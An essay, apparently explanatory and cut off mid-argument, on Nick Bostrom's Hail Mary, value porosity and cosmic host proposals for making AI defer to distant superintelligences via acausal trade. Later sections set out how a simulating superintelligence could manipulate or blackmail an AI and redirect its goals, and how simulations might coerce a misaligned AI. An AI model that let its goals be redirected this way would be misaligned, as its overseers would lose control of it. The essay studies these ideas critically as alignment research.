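# Nick Bostrom's Hail Mary and Cosmic Host Proposals: Building AI That Defers to Other Superintelligences

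## The problem Bostrom set out to solve and the first Hail Mary versions

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who writes on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI or other mind that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. In 2014 Bostrom proposed the Hail Mary approach, a fallback in case nobody finds a way to give a superintelligence human values in time. Its developers would instead build it to follow the lead of other superintelligences that it believes may exist elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) made the related claim that humanity has reason to build AI that respects the norms of a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence.

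### Value loading

The 2014 proposal addresses what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to give an AI a chosen goal so that it actually pursues it. Engineers could also try to keep a powerful system safe by restricting what it can do, but in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, Bostrom treats such restrictions as a stopgap because the system's own goals will eventually have to be acceptable.

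Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, illustrates the difficulty with two goals. The first, "compute as many digits of pi as possible", is fairly easy to program and probably disastrous. A superintelligence that cared about nothing else would have reason to turn all the matter within its reach, including inhabited planets, into computers. The second is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI with this goal would do what humanity would ask of it if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of this debate has taken place.) The AI would act on these idealised wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. Bostrom thinks CEV might well turn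 out favourably, but he calls it far beyond our ability to code. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the goal for builders who are extremely confident that they can aim an AI at complicated targets. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) likewise says that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions make no difference.

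In the book, Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a score. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and defining it with other human words ("enjoyment", "fulfilment") doesn't help, because those words also have to be defined, until everything is expressed in arithmetic and memory addresses. Timing adds to the difficulty. Bostrom pictures a "seed AI", a modest program that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed is too simple to represent a concept like happiness, while the mature system can represent it but has reason to resist any change to its existing goals. An AI could therefore understand exactly what its makers meant and still have no motivation to do it.

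One way round is to give the AI a pointer to some values and leave it to find out what they are. Bostrom imagines a sealed envelope with a description of values inside, and an AI whose goal is to realise whatever the description says. The AI would form guesses, look for evidence and, so long as it thought the letter might well concern human welfare, avoid doing anything irreversible. In the book's notation, slightly simplified, such an agent chooses the action *y* that maximises

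Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

Here *w* runs over possible worlds, *E* is the agent's evidence, and *U* runs over candidate utility functions. V(U) is the statement that *U* is the right one, the one in the envelope. So the agent scores each possible world by every candidate, weighting each candidate by the probability that it is right. The formula doesn't define "right", and defining it is most of the problem. CEV would be one way to fill in V. The Hail Mary instead counts a utility function as right if it expresses what other superintelligences want.

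### Other superintelligences and acausal trade

This presupposes that there is somebody to follow. Bostrom gives several independent reasons to think so. If the universe is flat or open, roughly the same everywhere and simple in its overall shape, then it is infinite and would hold infinitely many advanced civilisations. A finite universe might still be large enough to make many of them likely. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of other universes. We may also be living in a computer simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists. The part of the universe that we can observe is big enough to contain other civilisations, but Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that it does.

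Most of these beings would be permanently out of reach. No signal could pass between Earth and a civilisation in another universe. An AI on Earth could still reason about what kinds of minds tend to arise and what they tend to want, and this one-way reasoning is enough for most of the early Hail Mary versions. If the distant minds also reason about the AI, something like a bargain becomes possible.

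That bargain is called acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes it as an exchange between agents that cannot communicate and may never have seen any sign of each other. Each works out what the other would like and does it, and both gain as a result. The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers a version in which the players are two AIs with identical source code. Each AI's choice is then strong evidence of what the other will choose, so cooperating looks sensible. Acausal trade doesn't require the two agents to be alike, only that each can predict the other well.

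In an example from LessWrong, agent T has goals that take a lot of time to fulfil, and agent S has goals that take a lot of space. But T is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, while S is in one with plenty of time and little space. To add some invented numbers, suppose each agent can produce 1 unit of what it values by working for itself, or 10 units of what the other values by working for the other. If each works for the other, both get 10 units instead of 1.

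T should not try to collect 11 by cheating and working for itself, because S works for T only if it predicts that T will work for S. S can predict a plan to cheat, and T would then get only 1.

The trade depends on the quality of the predictions, on each side having something worth offering, and on a disputed view of rational choice. An agent that considers only what its action causes will defect, because nothing it does can affect the other universe. *Acausal Trade*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, distinguishes between a copy of yourself in the next room, whom you will meet after deciding, and a copy in another universe, whom you will never meet. The author thinks there is a simple way to break the trade in the second case, which is the one that matters for most of Bostrom's hypothetical partners.

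### Box 12 and the name

The Hail Mary first reached a wide readership in Box 12 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Two recent (half-baked) ideas". (The other idea, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, would define an AI's goal by what a simulated human would say after being given enormous computing power.) The Hail Mary rests on the hope that some civilisations elsewhere manage the arrival of superintelligence well and end up with values that overlap a good deal with ours. Earth's AI would estimate what their superintelligences would want it to do and, where it was unsure, try to accommodate the possibilities, weighted by probability.

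Bostrom suggests that it could be easier to direct an AI to the preferences of alien superintelligences than to those of humans, because superintelligences might have a distinctive structure. Programmers who cannot define happiness might still be able to write a detector, code that searches the AI's internal model of the world for whatever represents a superintelligence and then reads off its preferences. However, they may have to write the detector before they know how the AI will represent the world. Bostrom says that this looks difficult, but that perhaps some clever solution will turn up.

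The name comes from American football, where a Hail Mary is a very long forward pass that a team throws in desperation when time has nearly run out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the 2014 paper, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, found the label confusing because a Hail Mary pass is a long shot at a big win, whereas Bostrom was after a high probability of a small one. The commenter is partly right, since Bostrom does aim lower than CEV because he hopes that a lower target is easier to hit. But he speaks only of "some chance" of an acceptable outcome, and in the book he grants that the approach takes faith that sufficiently like-minded superintelligences exist. The name's suggestion of desperation also fits, since *Value porosity*, a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, presents the idea as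 something to use when people need a solution and lack confidence in the available ones.

### Copying, asking and looking for beacons

By Bostrom's account, in the oldest version Earth's AI would copy the physical structures that it believed alien superintelligences would build, without considering preferences. If a well-run alien civilisation fills its galaxy with something worth having, a second galaxy full of the same thing is presumably worth having too, and certainly better than a galaxy of paperclips (the stock example of a worthless goal that an AI might acquire by accident).

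The AI would not know exactly what the aliens build, so it would have to settle for something similar, and programmers would have to define what counts as similar. A crude measure based on size and mass would match a large person with a cylinder of the same size and mass rather than with a small person, who is more similar in any sense we care about. In the book, Bostrom makes the same point with a brain, which by a crude physical measure might resemble a Camembert cheese more than it resembles a computer running a perfect emulation of that brain. The programmers would also need to define space, time and matter in code. Even a perfect copy would do nothing in particular for the people living on Earth, since the aliens did not build with them in mind.

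Asking an alien superintelligence what it wants avoids most of these problems. In the version that relies on a hypothetical question, the AI imagines a screen appearing in the alien's field of view. The message on it describes Earth's AI and its situation, and requests the source code of a program the alien would like Earth's AI to run. No screen actually appears, but Earth's AI works out how the alien would answer and acts on that.

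This version no longer needs a measure of similarity, and the alien, which is much better than we are at putting values into code, does that hard work. It could also allow for local circumstances in its instructions. The programmers still have to specify the detector, a standard way of putting a question to an imagined mind, and a definition of "what it would answer if asked". They could avoid that last definition only by restricting the AI to aliens that actually receive such a message, who may be extremely rare.

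The answer may also be unwelcome, because an alien superintelligence might send a program that serves the superintelligence itself rather than the considered wishes of the civilisation that built it. Bostrom suggests two ways to improve the odds. The AI could consult many aliens and combine their answers, perhaps by letting the programs they specify negotiate a joint proposal inside secure compartments. Or it could consult only the aliens most likely to be friendly, judging by how they came about. In the book he mentions descent from an emulated brain, little use of evolutionary algorithms, and a slow and controlled rise to superintelligence as possible signs of trustworthiness. Both remedies add to what the programmers must define. If every superintelligence gets a vote, for instance, an alien has a reason to create thousands of copies of itself, so the code must also recognise which ones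 arose independently. The signs of trustworthiness are also guesswork, since nobody has seen a superintelligence emerge and turn out friendly.

Beacons are the most basic option. The AI looks for messages that alien superintelligences have actually created, stating a utility function in some simple format, and adopts what it finds. It does not have to observe a beacon directly if it has grounds to believe that beacons of a certain kind exist. Programmers would have to specify only what a beacon looks like. The aliens would have to foresee that young civilisations might build such an AI, guess which format its programmers would choose, and decide that the influence was worth the effort. This is close to acausal trade, which the copying and asking versions do not require.

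The aliens would not know the details of Earth's situation, so they could hardly tailor their beacons to it, and Bostrom notes that they might be unable to help particular people alive today. He also worries that if more beacons bring more influence, alien superintelligences would have a reason to compete by devoting large amounts of resources to building them. Later in the same paper, he proposes a version called value porosity, which explicitly uses acausal trade.

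### What readers objected

In early 2015 a reading group on LessWrong reached this part of the book. Its discussion thread, *Superintelligence 21*, contains some of the earliest criticism of the Hail Mary, along with a few replies.

Much of the discussion concerned a note in which Bostrom concedes that the approach would fail if every civilisation tried a Hail Mary: "Somebody has to do it the hard way." One participant asked why, since the AI gets all its information about aliens from its own modelling, it couldn't do whatever it would do if aliens with values existed. Another agreed that the actual existence of aliens nearby makes no difference, but answered that some *possible* civilisation must still build an AI that does not defer. If every civilisation the AI can imagine reasons as we do and builds an AI that defers, the AI finds only other AIs that are also trying to defer.

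A third participant hoped that the AIs could sort this out among themselves. AIs that discovered they were all deferring could use some local fact, such as their position in space or the energy they had left, to settle which of them should decide for itself, much as the identical cells of an early embryo use an outside asymmetry such as gravity to begin taking on different roles. Somebody then asked whether that choice belongs to the civilisation rather than its AI. The reply was that it depends on how far the AI's instructions to defer go, and on its decision theory.

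A deeper weakness of the embryo idea is that an AI picked to decide for itself would need values, and its builders resorted to a Hail Mary because they had no way to supply any. The plan is also more likely to fail through deference to AIs with the wrong goals than through universal deference. Some civilisations will try to load values directly and fail, and their AIs will have definite goals, such as making paperclips. The more often this happens, the more these AIs will outnumber the superintelligences worth asking, so the filters matter a great deal.

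One participant in *Superintelligence 21* also raised a moral objection, calling the Hail Mary a desperate move and expecting it to involve "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. The easiest and most accurate way to model an alien civilisation may be to simulate its members in full, and if those simulated members can suffer, the AI's research has created victims. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on how distant agents might deal with one another, offers a partial answer. It points out that such agents can reason about each other through arguments or formal proofs, which take far less computation than nested simulations. That may be enough to predict whether another agent will keep a bargain, but working out in detail what an alien civilisation came to value, after a long and accidental history, seems to require much more.

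Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists mind crime among several dangers. If the AI models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, that superintelligence might manipulate its way out, or blackmail the AI by threatening something terrible unless the AI adopts its goals. The AI might also come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and act to suit whoever is running it. The entry recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. A sceptic replied there that an AI with that much computing power will already be thinking about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness correctly, a problem we must solve in any case. The answer was that the danger lies in an AI whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities, and which then models something smaller than itself but hostile and unrestrained.

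Whoever is right, the Hail Mary is incompatible with Arbital's advice, because its method depends entirely on thinking about alien superintelligences. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a LessWrong post on Bostrom's later proposal, warns that very different civilisations may have different decision theories or background assumptions, which would make attempts to model them unreliable.

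The participant who raised mind crime suggested aiming the Hail Mary at a wiser humanity instead of at "utterly alien civilizations". The target would be the AI that humanity would have built if everyone on Earth had taken AI safety more seriously and agreed to spend a few hundred years working out the issues before building a superintelligence. This removes most of the worry about whether the target's values resemble ours. But the participant recognised that somebody would have to express "if everyone in our civilization had taken AI safety more seriously" in code. Bostrom had turned to superintelligences because they might be recognisable by their structure alone, without any definition of human concepts, and a wiser humanity is not recognisable in that way.

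## The 2014 value porosity proposal

Value porosity, the main idea of the 2014 paper, turns the Hail Mary into a trade. The builders give their AI a wish that distant superintelligences can satisfy using very few resources, and in return the AI gives those superintelligences' wishes some weight when it decides how to act locally.

Bostrom calls such a wish a porous value because, like a sponge, it occupies a lot of space but leaves most of it free for other things. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. A cookie is a small object that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte data file.

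### How the trade works

Earth's AI can make a cookie in its own region, but it cannot reach the others, so it cannot fulfil most of its wish alone. A superintelligence in another region could make the missing cookie there using very few of its resources. It reasons that an AI like ours probably exists, guesses which cookie that AI wants, and makes one if it predicts that our AI will do something for it in return. Our AI reasons in the same way about the distant superintelligences, estimates what they would like done near Earth, and does some of it.

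Some of the cookie-makers may want humans to do well, or may think that an AI should treat the species that built it decently. Although they know nothing about the particular people on Earth, our AI can use its own knowledge of them to act on a general wish such as "look after your makers". Bostrom counts this as an advantage over the copying version. He also thinks that sharing some influence with other civilisations may be decent, and might make them more likely to do the same.

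The plan fails if acausal trade doesn't work. Bostrom replies that whatever we build, a good future may depend on acausal trade turning out cooperatively.

### The formula and the galaxies

Builders can add a porous value to other goals. Let U1 be their best attempt at good values, and let U2 be a number from 0 to 1 that measures cookies, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have made one. Bostrom combines the two like this:

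U = U1(1 + gU2) + eU2, if U1 ≥ 0

U = U1(1 + g − gU2) + eU2, otherwise

Here *g* (gamma in the paper) sets how much cookies matter, and *e* (epsilon) is a tiny number. In the first line, cookies add a percentage bonus to whatever else the AI achieves. If *g* is 0.1, going from no cookies to all possible cookies raises the score by 10%.

The second line handles negative scores. Multiplying a negative number by a larger multiplier lowers it further, so with the first line alone, an AI whose U1 was below zero would have a reason to prevent cookies. In the second line, the multiplier starts at 1 + *g* and falls to 1 as cookies increase, so more cookies always raise the score. The *e* term covers the case where U1 is exactly zero and multiplying it has no effect.

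Because the bonus is a percentage, the builders don't need to know what U1 will end up measuring. This matters because Bostrom is planning for the case where they fail to give the AI the goal they intended. Suppose they aim for CEV and get an AI that maximises paperclips. With U1 alone, such an AI might have no interest in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only the paperclips it makes itself. Adding U2 would still give it some reason to please distant AIs.

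In Bostrom's example, the paperclip maximiser controls 10^11 galaxies, *g* is 0.1, and a deal would raise U2 by one percentage point. He writes that the AI would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies for this. He then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. That leaves 1,000 galaxies for humans.

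The starting figure is ten times too high. If paperclips are proportional to galaxies, raising U2 from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the AI's score by 1 + (0.1 × 0.01), or 1.001. The AI breaks even when it gives up *x* galaxies, where

(10^11 − x) × 1.001 = 10^11

This makes *x* about 10^8, and the three cuts then leave about 100 galaxies. (A figure of 10^9 would be right if *g* were 1.)

Bostrom's qualitative point still holds, because many human wishes are resource-satiable: a small share of the available resources would almost fully meet them. A hundred galaxies would be plenty for everyone now alive. But the three figures of 1% are only illustrations, and the example also assumes that the other alien AIs are on balance indifferent to humans rather than hostile.

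### Choosing a cookie

Bostrom lists five requirements for a cookie:

- It must be cheap for a superintelligence to build, since nobody values it for its own sake and an expensive one would eat up the gains from trade.
- It must be easy for us to program.
- Another civilisation at our level must find it hard to discover, because our AI should not reward people who make the file by accident and have little to offer.
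- Another superintelligence must find it easy to discover, or nobody can take up the offer.
- It must be unlikely to appear as a by-product of something else.

A data file looks promising because a program might recognise one without assuming anything about the physics of the world that contains it. But meeting one of the two requirements about discovery makes the other harder to meet, and Bostrom names no file that meets both. He suggests looking for a "semi-obscure Schelling point", a Schelling point being a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out.

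The aliens wouldn't have to guess right the first time. Bostrom notes that if a cookie takes no more resources to make than a floppy disk, a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10^24) different ones. But a septillion guesses cover only about 80 bits of uncertainty, and a one-megabyte file has eight million bits, so the file would have to follow from some short rule that the aliens could guess. The result of an enormously long calculation might work, since a civilisation like ours could never finish it, but the aliens would still have to guess which calculation.

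Bostrom explains why human DNA would fail as the cookie. It might seem to limit our trade to AIs from human-like civilisations, because an AI whose makers shared our genome could find the cookie in its own ancestry, while other AIs would have almost no chance of hitting on it. But in a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could find the cookie. A universe large enough to contain our DNA twice would also contain so many other species that almost every plausible genome would be some young AI's cookie. An alien AI could then make nearly any genome file and expect somebody to want it, so we could no longer count on our trading partners being like us.

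### Counting the cookies

The builders also have to decide how to count cookies in U2. Suppose U2 is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. If only one volume in 10^200 has a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can barely change U2, and our AI will ignore them. Bostrom therefore prefers the fraction of *superintelligences* that make a cookie. But this again rewards alien AIs for copying themselves, and they might waste as much on competing as they stand to gain.

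An origin filter, which counts only superintelligences that arose independently, still leaves some bad incentives. For example, our AI might try to stop "baby universes" from forming if it expected few cookies from the AIs that would arise in them. Bostrom considers excluding every AI that ours could have affected. Filters might also select for friendliness, using clues such as the time between some historical milestone and a civilisation's first AI, if we knew which intervals were promising.

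The trade can fail if too many alien AIs make cookies, because each one's share of influence shrinks until it is worth no more than the resources needed to make the cookies. Bostrom would limit our AI's catchment area, perhaps to the *N* closest AIs, and have it ignore cookies from anywhere else. The trade can also fail if too many AIs want cookies, because distant superintelligences will then be making every plausible kind anyway, and ours can enjoy them without giving up influence in return.

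An exclusivity clause would prevent this free riding by counting only cookies made to trade with our AI. To code this, Bostrom suggests requiring one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted type K′ instead. This requires defining what would have happened otherwise, a problem that also made the asking version hard to program.

The paper ends with a more general suggestion, utility diversification, in which builders who cannot choose between several plausible goals combine the leading candidates. If human values are resource-satiable and the AI controls billions of galaxies, giving those values some weight matters more than excluding other goals. Adding a component that is at worst neutral takes only a fraction of the resources, though adding a malevolent one could be disastrous. The case is weaker for values such as classical utilitarianism, on which another happy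 mind is worth as much after ten billion as after ten. Even then, one structure can sometimes serve two goals.

### Would distant AIs pay?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the best-known case against expecting this kind of rescue. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) accepts that agents can cooperate without communicating, but argues that they do so only when it gets them more of what they want. A paperclip maximiser would spare us only if someone gave it paperclips in return, not out of sympathy.

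One candidate is humanity in other branches of history where it built a safe AI. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such branches exist alongside ours. In the comments, Soares doubts that those humans would think the deal worth its transaction costs. They would have to fill part of their universe with paperclips in exchange for human flourishing in ours, when they could use the same matter for flourishing in their own. They also wouldn't know which AI to trade with, because the AI in one failed branch makes paperclips, the AI in another makes giant gold obelisks, and so on.

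Soares's third objection is that the surviving branches could give each failed branch very little help. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) quotes a comment in which Soares imagines that our success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. The surviving branches would then have so little weight that trading away all their matter could hardly get the rest of us one star. Soares thinks that looking further away for help doesn't solve this. People in branches that split from ours recently would care about us in particular, but nearly all of them are dead too. Distant aliens may survive in larger numbers, but they have far more failed civilisations to choose from.

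The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under Soares's post that much of it argues against the wrong claim. Greenblatt agrees that decision theory won't get us a large share of the universe, but thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. The corrected figure from Bostrom's example, 100 galaxies out of 10^11, is a billionth, which is within that range. Greenblatt also warns that such an AI might still kill a huge number of people while fighting for control or racing against rivals.

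Matolcsi tries to show how the payment could work. If humanity succeeds, it runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. A simulated AI receives ten real planets if it commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. By sparing us, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare us. Matolcsi regards this as a form of acausal trade that is easier to think about.

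The simulators can learn what the AI wants by watching it, then reward it accordingly. Matolcsi answers the concern about thinning out by saying that the rewards need not come from branches that split off recently, only from civilisations similar enough to have had the same idea.

Matolcsi concedes that survivors may have to give up much more than a planet, but he thinks they would still agree to the trade. Sparing Earth might delay the AI's expansion into space, and he estimates that a year's delay could make it lose up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could otherwise reach. In Bostrom's example, that fraction would be 1,000 galaxies, ten times what the corrected formula sets aside for humans.

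In the comments, the decision theorist Wei Dai objected that nothing we promise today would bind our descendants, who may have better uses for the planets. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which AIs that ignore humans come to no harm. Matolcsi replied that the victorious AI would have to outbid humanity, which would be a bad deal for an AI that cares only about the number of its paperclips. After discussing a possible bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that simulators could copy a real case by waiting until nearby aliens were about to launch a dangerous AI. He also conceded that an AI facing convincing simulations should accept the trade, at least under certain conditions.

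Soares's objections concern AIs that nobody designed to be good trading partners, and Bostrom's cookie addresses several of them. Distant AIs don't need to know whether ours makes paperclips or obelisks if they can guess the cookie. They offer a file instead of half a universe, and our AI cannot make the distant cookies itself. Spreading a benefactor's resources across many failed civilisations also matters less, because a benefactor that can make a septillion files can trade with a great many of them.

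But the cookie does not make the buyers care about us. Soares asks why distant simulators would spend their resources on humans rather than on gold obelisks, and the same question applies to aliens who have bought influence with cookies. An alien AI that just likes happy minds can create them at home. It needs to buy help on Earth only if it cares about the particular people here or about how AIs treat their makers. Bostrom has AIs with these concerns in mind, but nobody knows how common they are.

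### Manipulation from a distance

An AI that wants cookies still risks being manipulated if it models distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how one such attack would work. A superintelligence simulates huge numbers of AIs like ours. Our AI can't tell itself apart from them, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. The superintelligence can then influence what our AI believes about the causes of everything it observes. If our AI's goals refer to those causes (to "my programmers", say), the superintelligence can redirect those goals.

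Our AI harms itself because of what it believes the attacker would do. Matolcsi wants to use essentially the same method to save us, so an AI that his simulations could sway might also be swayed by less friendly simulators. A cookie-loving AI has the further weakness that it can never check whether a distant cookie exists. It has to rely on its model of the distant AIs to judge both what they want and whether they have made the cookies.

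In the comments, Paul Christiano hoped that an AI that kept wrongly predicting it was in a simulation would learn to stop. Arbital's discussion includes a reply that the belief might be correct, since simulating a young AI takes little compute and an attacker could actually create the simulated copies.

### Could anyone install it?

Soares argues generally against clever bargains with AI: "Those who can deal with devils, don't need to". Anyone who understands an AI well enough to verify that it will keep a bargain that benefits humans could more easily build one that helps them unconditionally. The argument doesn't apply directly to cookies, because the distant superintelligences do the verifying. The builders only have to install the goal, and "this file exists" looks much easier to write in code than "humans flourish".

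After all its repairs, though, the goal is closer to "the fraction of the *N* nearest independently arising superintelligences that made this file and otherwise wouldn't have". To define independent origin, a programmer would need a way to trace where an AI came from, and that might also let the programmer point the AI to its own makers and tell it to leave them some resources. This falls far short of CEV, but it provides modest care for humans and doesn't depend on aliens. The builders would also have to give the AI a decision theory that takes acausal trade seriously. Otherwise, it would want distant superintelligences to make the file but do nothing to bring that about.

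The developers of today's leading AI systems don't write a utility function. They train a neural network on text and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback, so they have no line of code in which to insert U2. Soares expected in 2022 that training would leave an AI pursuing assorted things that only correlated with the training signal, and that the hard part would be getting it to pursue a chosen feature of the world. A file in another universe is an extreme case of such a feature. Trainers can observe how an AI treats people, but they can't observe whether it has obtained a distant cookie, so they could reward it for talking about cookies but not for obtaining one.

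Training also makes the cookie a less reliable safeguard. In Bostrom's formula, U1 and U2 are separate terms, so U1 can go wrong while U2 stays intact. In a trained network, the same process would produce both goals, and whatever corrupted one could easily corrupt the other.

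## The 2024 argument for respecting a cosmic host

The cookie gives distant superintelligences something to trade for. In later work, Bostrom considers whether they might have a claim on us even without a bargain. The idea first appears in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), a set of numbered notes on the nature of morality. *Base Camp* treats morality, law and custom as broadly similar ways for a group to regulate its members' behavior. On this view, a group's moral norms are the rules that would describe its members' praise and blame if they corrected their simple mistakes. Suppose villagers condemn anyone who drinks from a certain well, but only because they wrongly believe that drinking poisons the water. Their anger doesn't show that the village has a moral norm against drinking there.

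Groups sit inside larger groups. A professional society has its own rules, but its members also belong to a country and to humanity. Bostrom conjectures that this nesting continues upwards, with the cosmic host at the top. He expects the host's norms to be better thought out than ours, because superintelligences could do the reflecting that humans can only imagine doing.

To explain why anyone on Earth should care about rules at that level, he describes a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker has no direct contact with the senior manager but still has reason to learn what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will react.

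Bostrom also guesses that, under cosmic norms, we should avoid harming local examples of whatever the host cares about, cooperate where everyone gains, be modest, and secure resources that we later place under the norms' control. Beside the last item he writes "Prevent xrisk and build AI?" (xrisk is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential). He even recommends rescuing a bumblebee that strays into the house, as a way to "play C with the great unknown", where C is the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma.

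### From a host to a good cosmic citizen

The 2024 paper is a bulleted outline that Bostrom labels a draft, version 0.5. Its headings are the successive steps of an argument, and Bostrom hedges most of them with "may" or "might".

The argument starts from the claim that a cosmic host probably exists. Bostrom's reasons are much the same as for the Hail Mary, but he now also counts gods and any superintelligences that humans build later.

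The host may not control every region. Some places may be too far away, and a simulator may have reasons not to interfere. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could guarantee it with a legal serum, but they don't use it because they respect the child's autonomy, though they still hope. A host could likewise care about what we do without forcing us. It might also care for strategic reasons. One superintelligence might want humans to act a certain way because another is predicting what humans do and will adjust its own behaviour accordingly.

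The host could influence us indirectly through acausal trade, by making things go better in regions we care about if it predicts we will respect its wishes here. It could also gain direct power over us later, for instance if we meet one of its members or build an AI that becomes one.

Cosmic norms can exist only if the host's members agree on something. Bostrom accepts that they might have conflicting aims, but he suggests several ways they could still agree. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might converge on similar values. AIs that escape their makers' intentions might nearly all go wrong in the same direction. Even enemies can want a common rule, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

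If such norms exist, we have a prudential reason to respect them, since the host may affect things we care about. Bostrom adds three possible moral grounds:

- **Constitutive.** Cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. This fits the account in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, where moral truths depend on what a community would praise and blame.
- **Derivative.** Ordinary moral reasons for deferring to others might apply. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train and everybody else has asked to keep the window open, you have some reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. Similarly, guests follow odd house rules, and immigrants obey laws that they had no part in making.
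- **Epistemic.** If moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, superintelligences probably know more of it than we do, as they know more about nearly everything else.

The train example depends on the other passengers having asked, and as far as we know the host has asked for nothing. The passengers also have to sit in the draught, whereas a civilisation in another universe will never feel the effects of what we do. The comparison with a guest fits a simulator, who in some sense owns the world we live in, much better than it fits distant aliens.

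Bostrom therefore concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen that respects the host's norms as its own power grows and contributes to the common good without demanding its own way. He compares this to raising a child. The superintelligence may keep some resources for its own purposes and may have some say in the norms, but we don't decide how much. Votes might go to each civilisation, to each joule of free energy, or mostly to whoever arrived first, and he thinks it would be wrong to pick the scheme that seems fairest to us and insist on it.

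He also warns that how we reach our decision may matter, and that "Game theory may be morally suspect." This is in tension with the rest of his argument, because his account of how the host influences us relies heavily on strategic prediction.

### Would the host want us to hurry?

The host can have little influence here at present, because humans know almost nothing about its norms, are seldom motivated to follow them, and have little power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could do better in each respect, so Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build one, provided the host expects our region to go better as a result. The host might not welcome a quarrelsome AI, but an AI fully aligned with the host would pose little risk to it, since the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

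Bostrom tentatively suggests that delay in itself probably matters little to a host, although he notes that about 60 million people die each year. (He equates this with 1.4% of everyone alive, but it is closer to 0.75%.) He worries more that most delays increase the risk that superintelligence never arrives. In the meantime, a new weapon could wipe us out, or a regime could use automated censorship and lie detectors to suppress dissent permanently.

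The kind of delay also matters. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In Scenario A, a developer with a lead of about a year works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits six months to double-check its safety mechanisms. In Scenario B, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models for six months. The pause in A ends by itself because competitors catch up. In B, attitudes could harden and the enforcement agencies could gain power while the ban lasts. Bostrom therefore thinks B does more to raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a temporary ban that became entrenched in this way.

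He is much less sure how timing affects the character of the AI. Waiting might give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. But the host might not want them to solve it. Human goals seem to be resource-satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI with our goals might be easy to live alongside. The host may prefer that we succeed if failed alignment tends to produce AIs with various competing, resource-hungry goals. But if failures everywhere produce the same goal, and most of the host's members are misaligned AIs with that goal, it may well prefer that we fail.

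Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that significantly raise the chance of never building superintelligence. If a delay doesn't significantly raise that chance, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, as long as the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. He adds that he hasn't tried to weigh every relevant consideration.

In Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), the futurist Giulio Prisco acknowledges these caveats but still gets the impression that Bostrom is "warming up to the idea that we should build superintelligence fast". Bostrom's argument doesn't go that far, because his host cares mainly about whether superintelligence arrives and how it behaves, and would lose very little from a short pause that ends by itself.

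In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for speed on other grounds, asking what would be best for people alive now. He sets aside "arcane" matters such as aliens, simulations, theology and trade between superintelligences, and cites the cosmic host paper in a footnote. He considers these matters relevant and important, but thinks including them would obscure some simpler points.

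In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless the launch kills everyone. If *x* is the probability that it does, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

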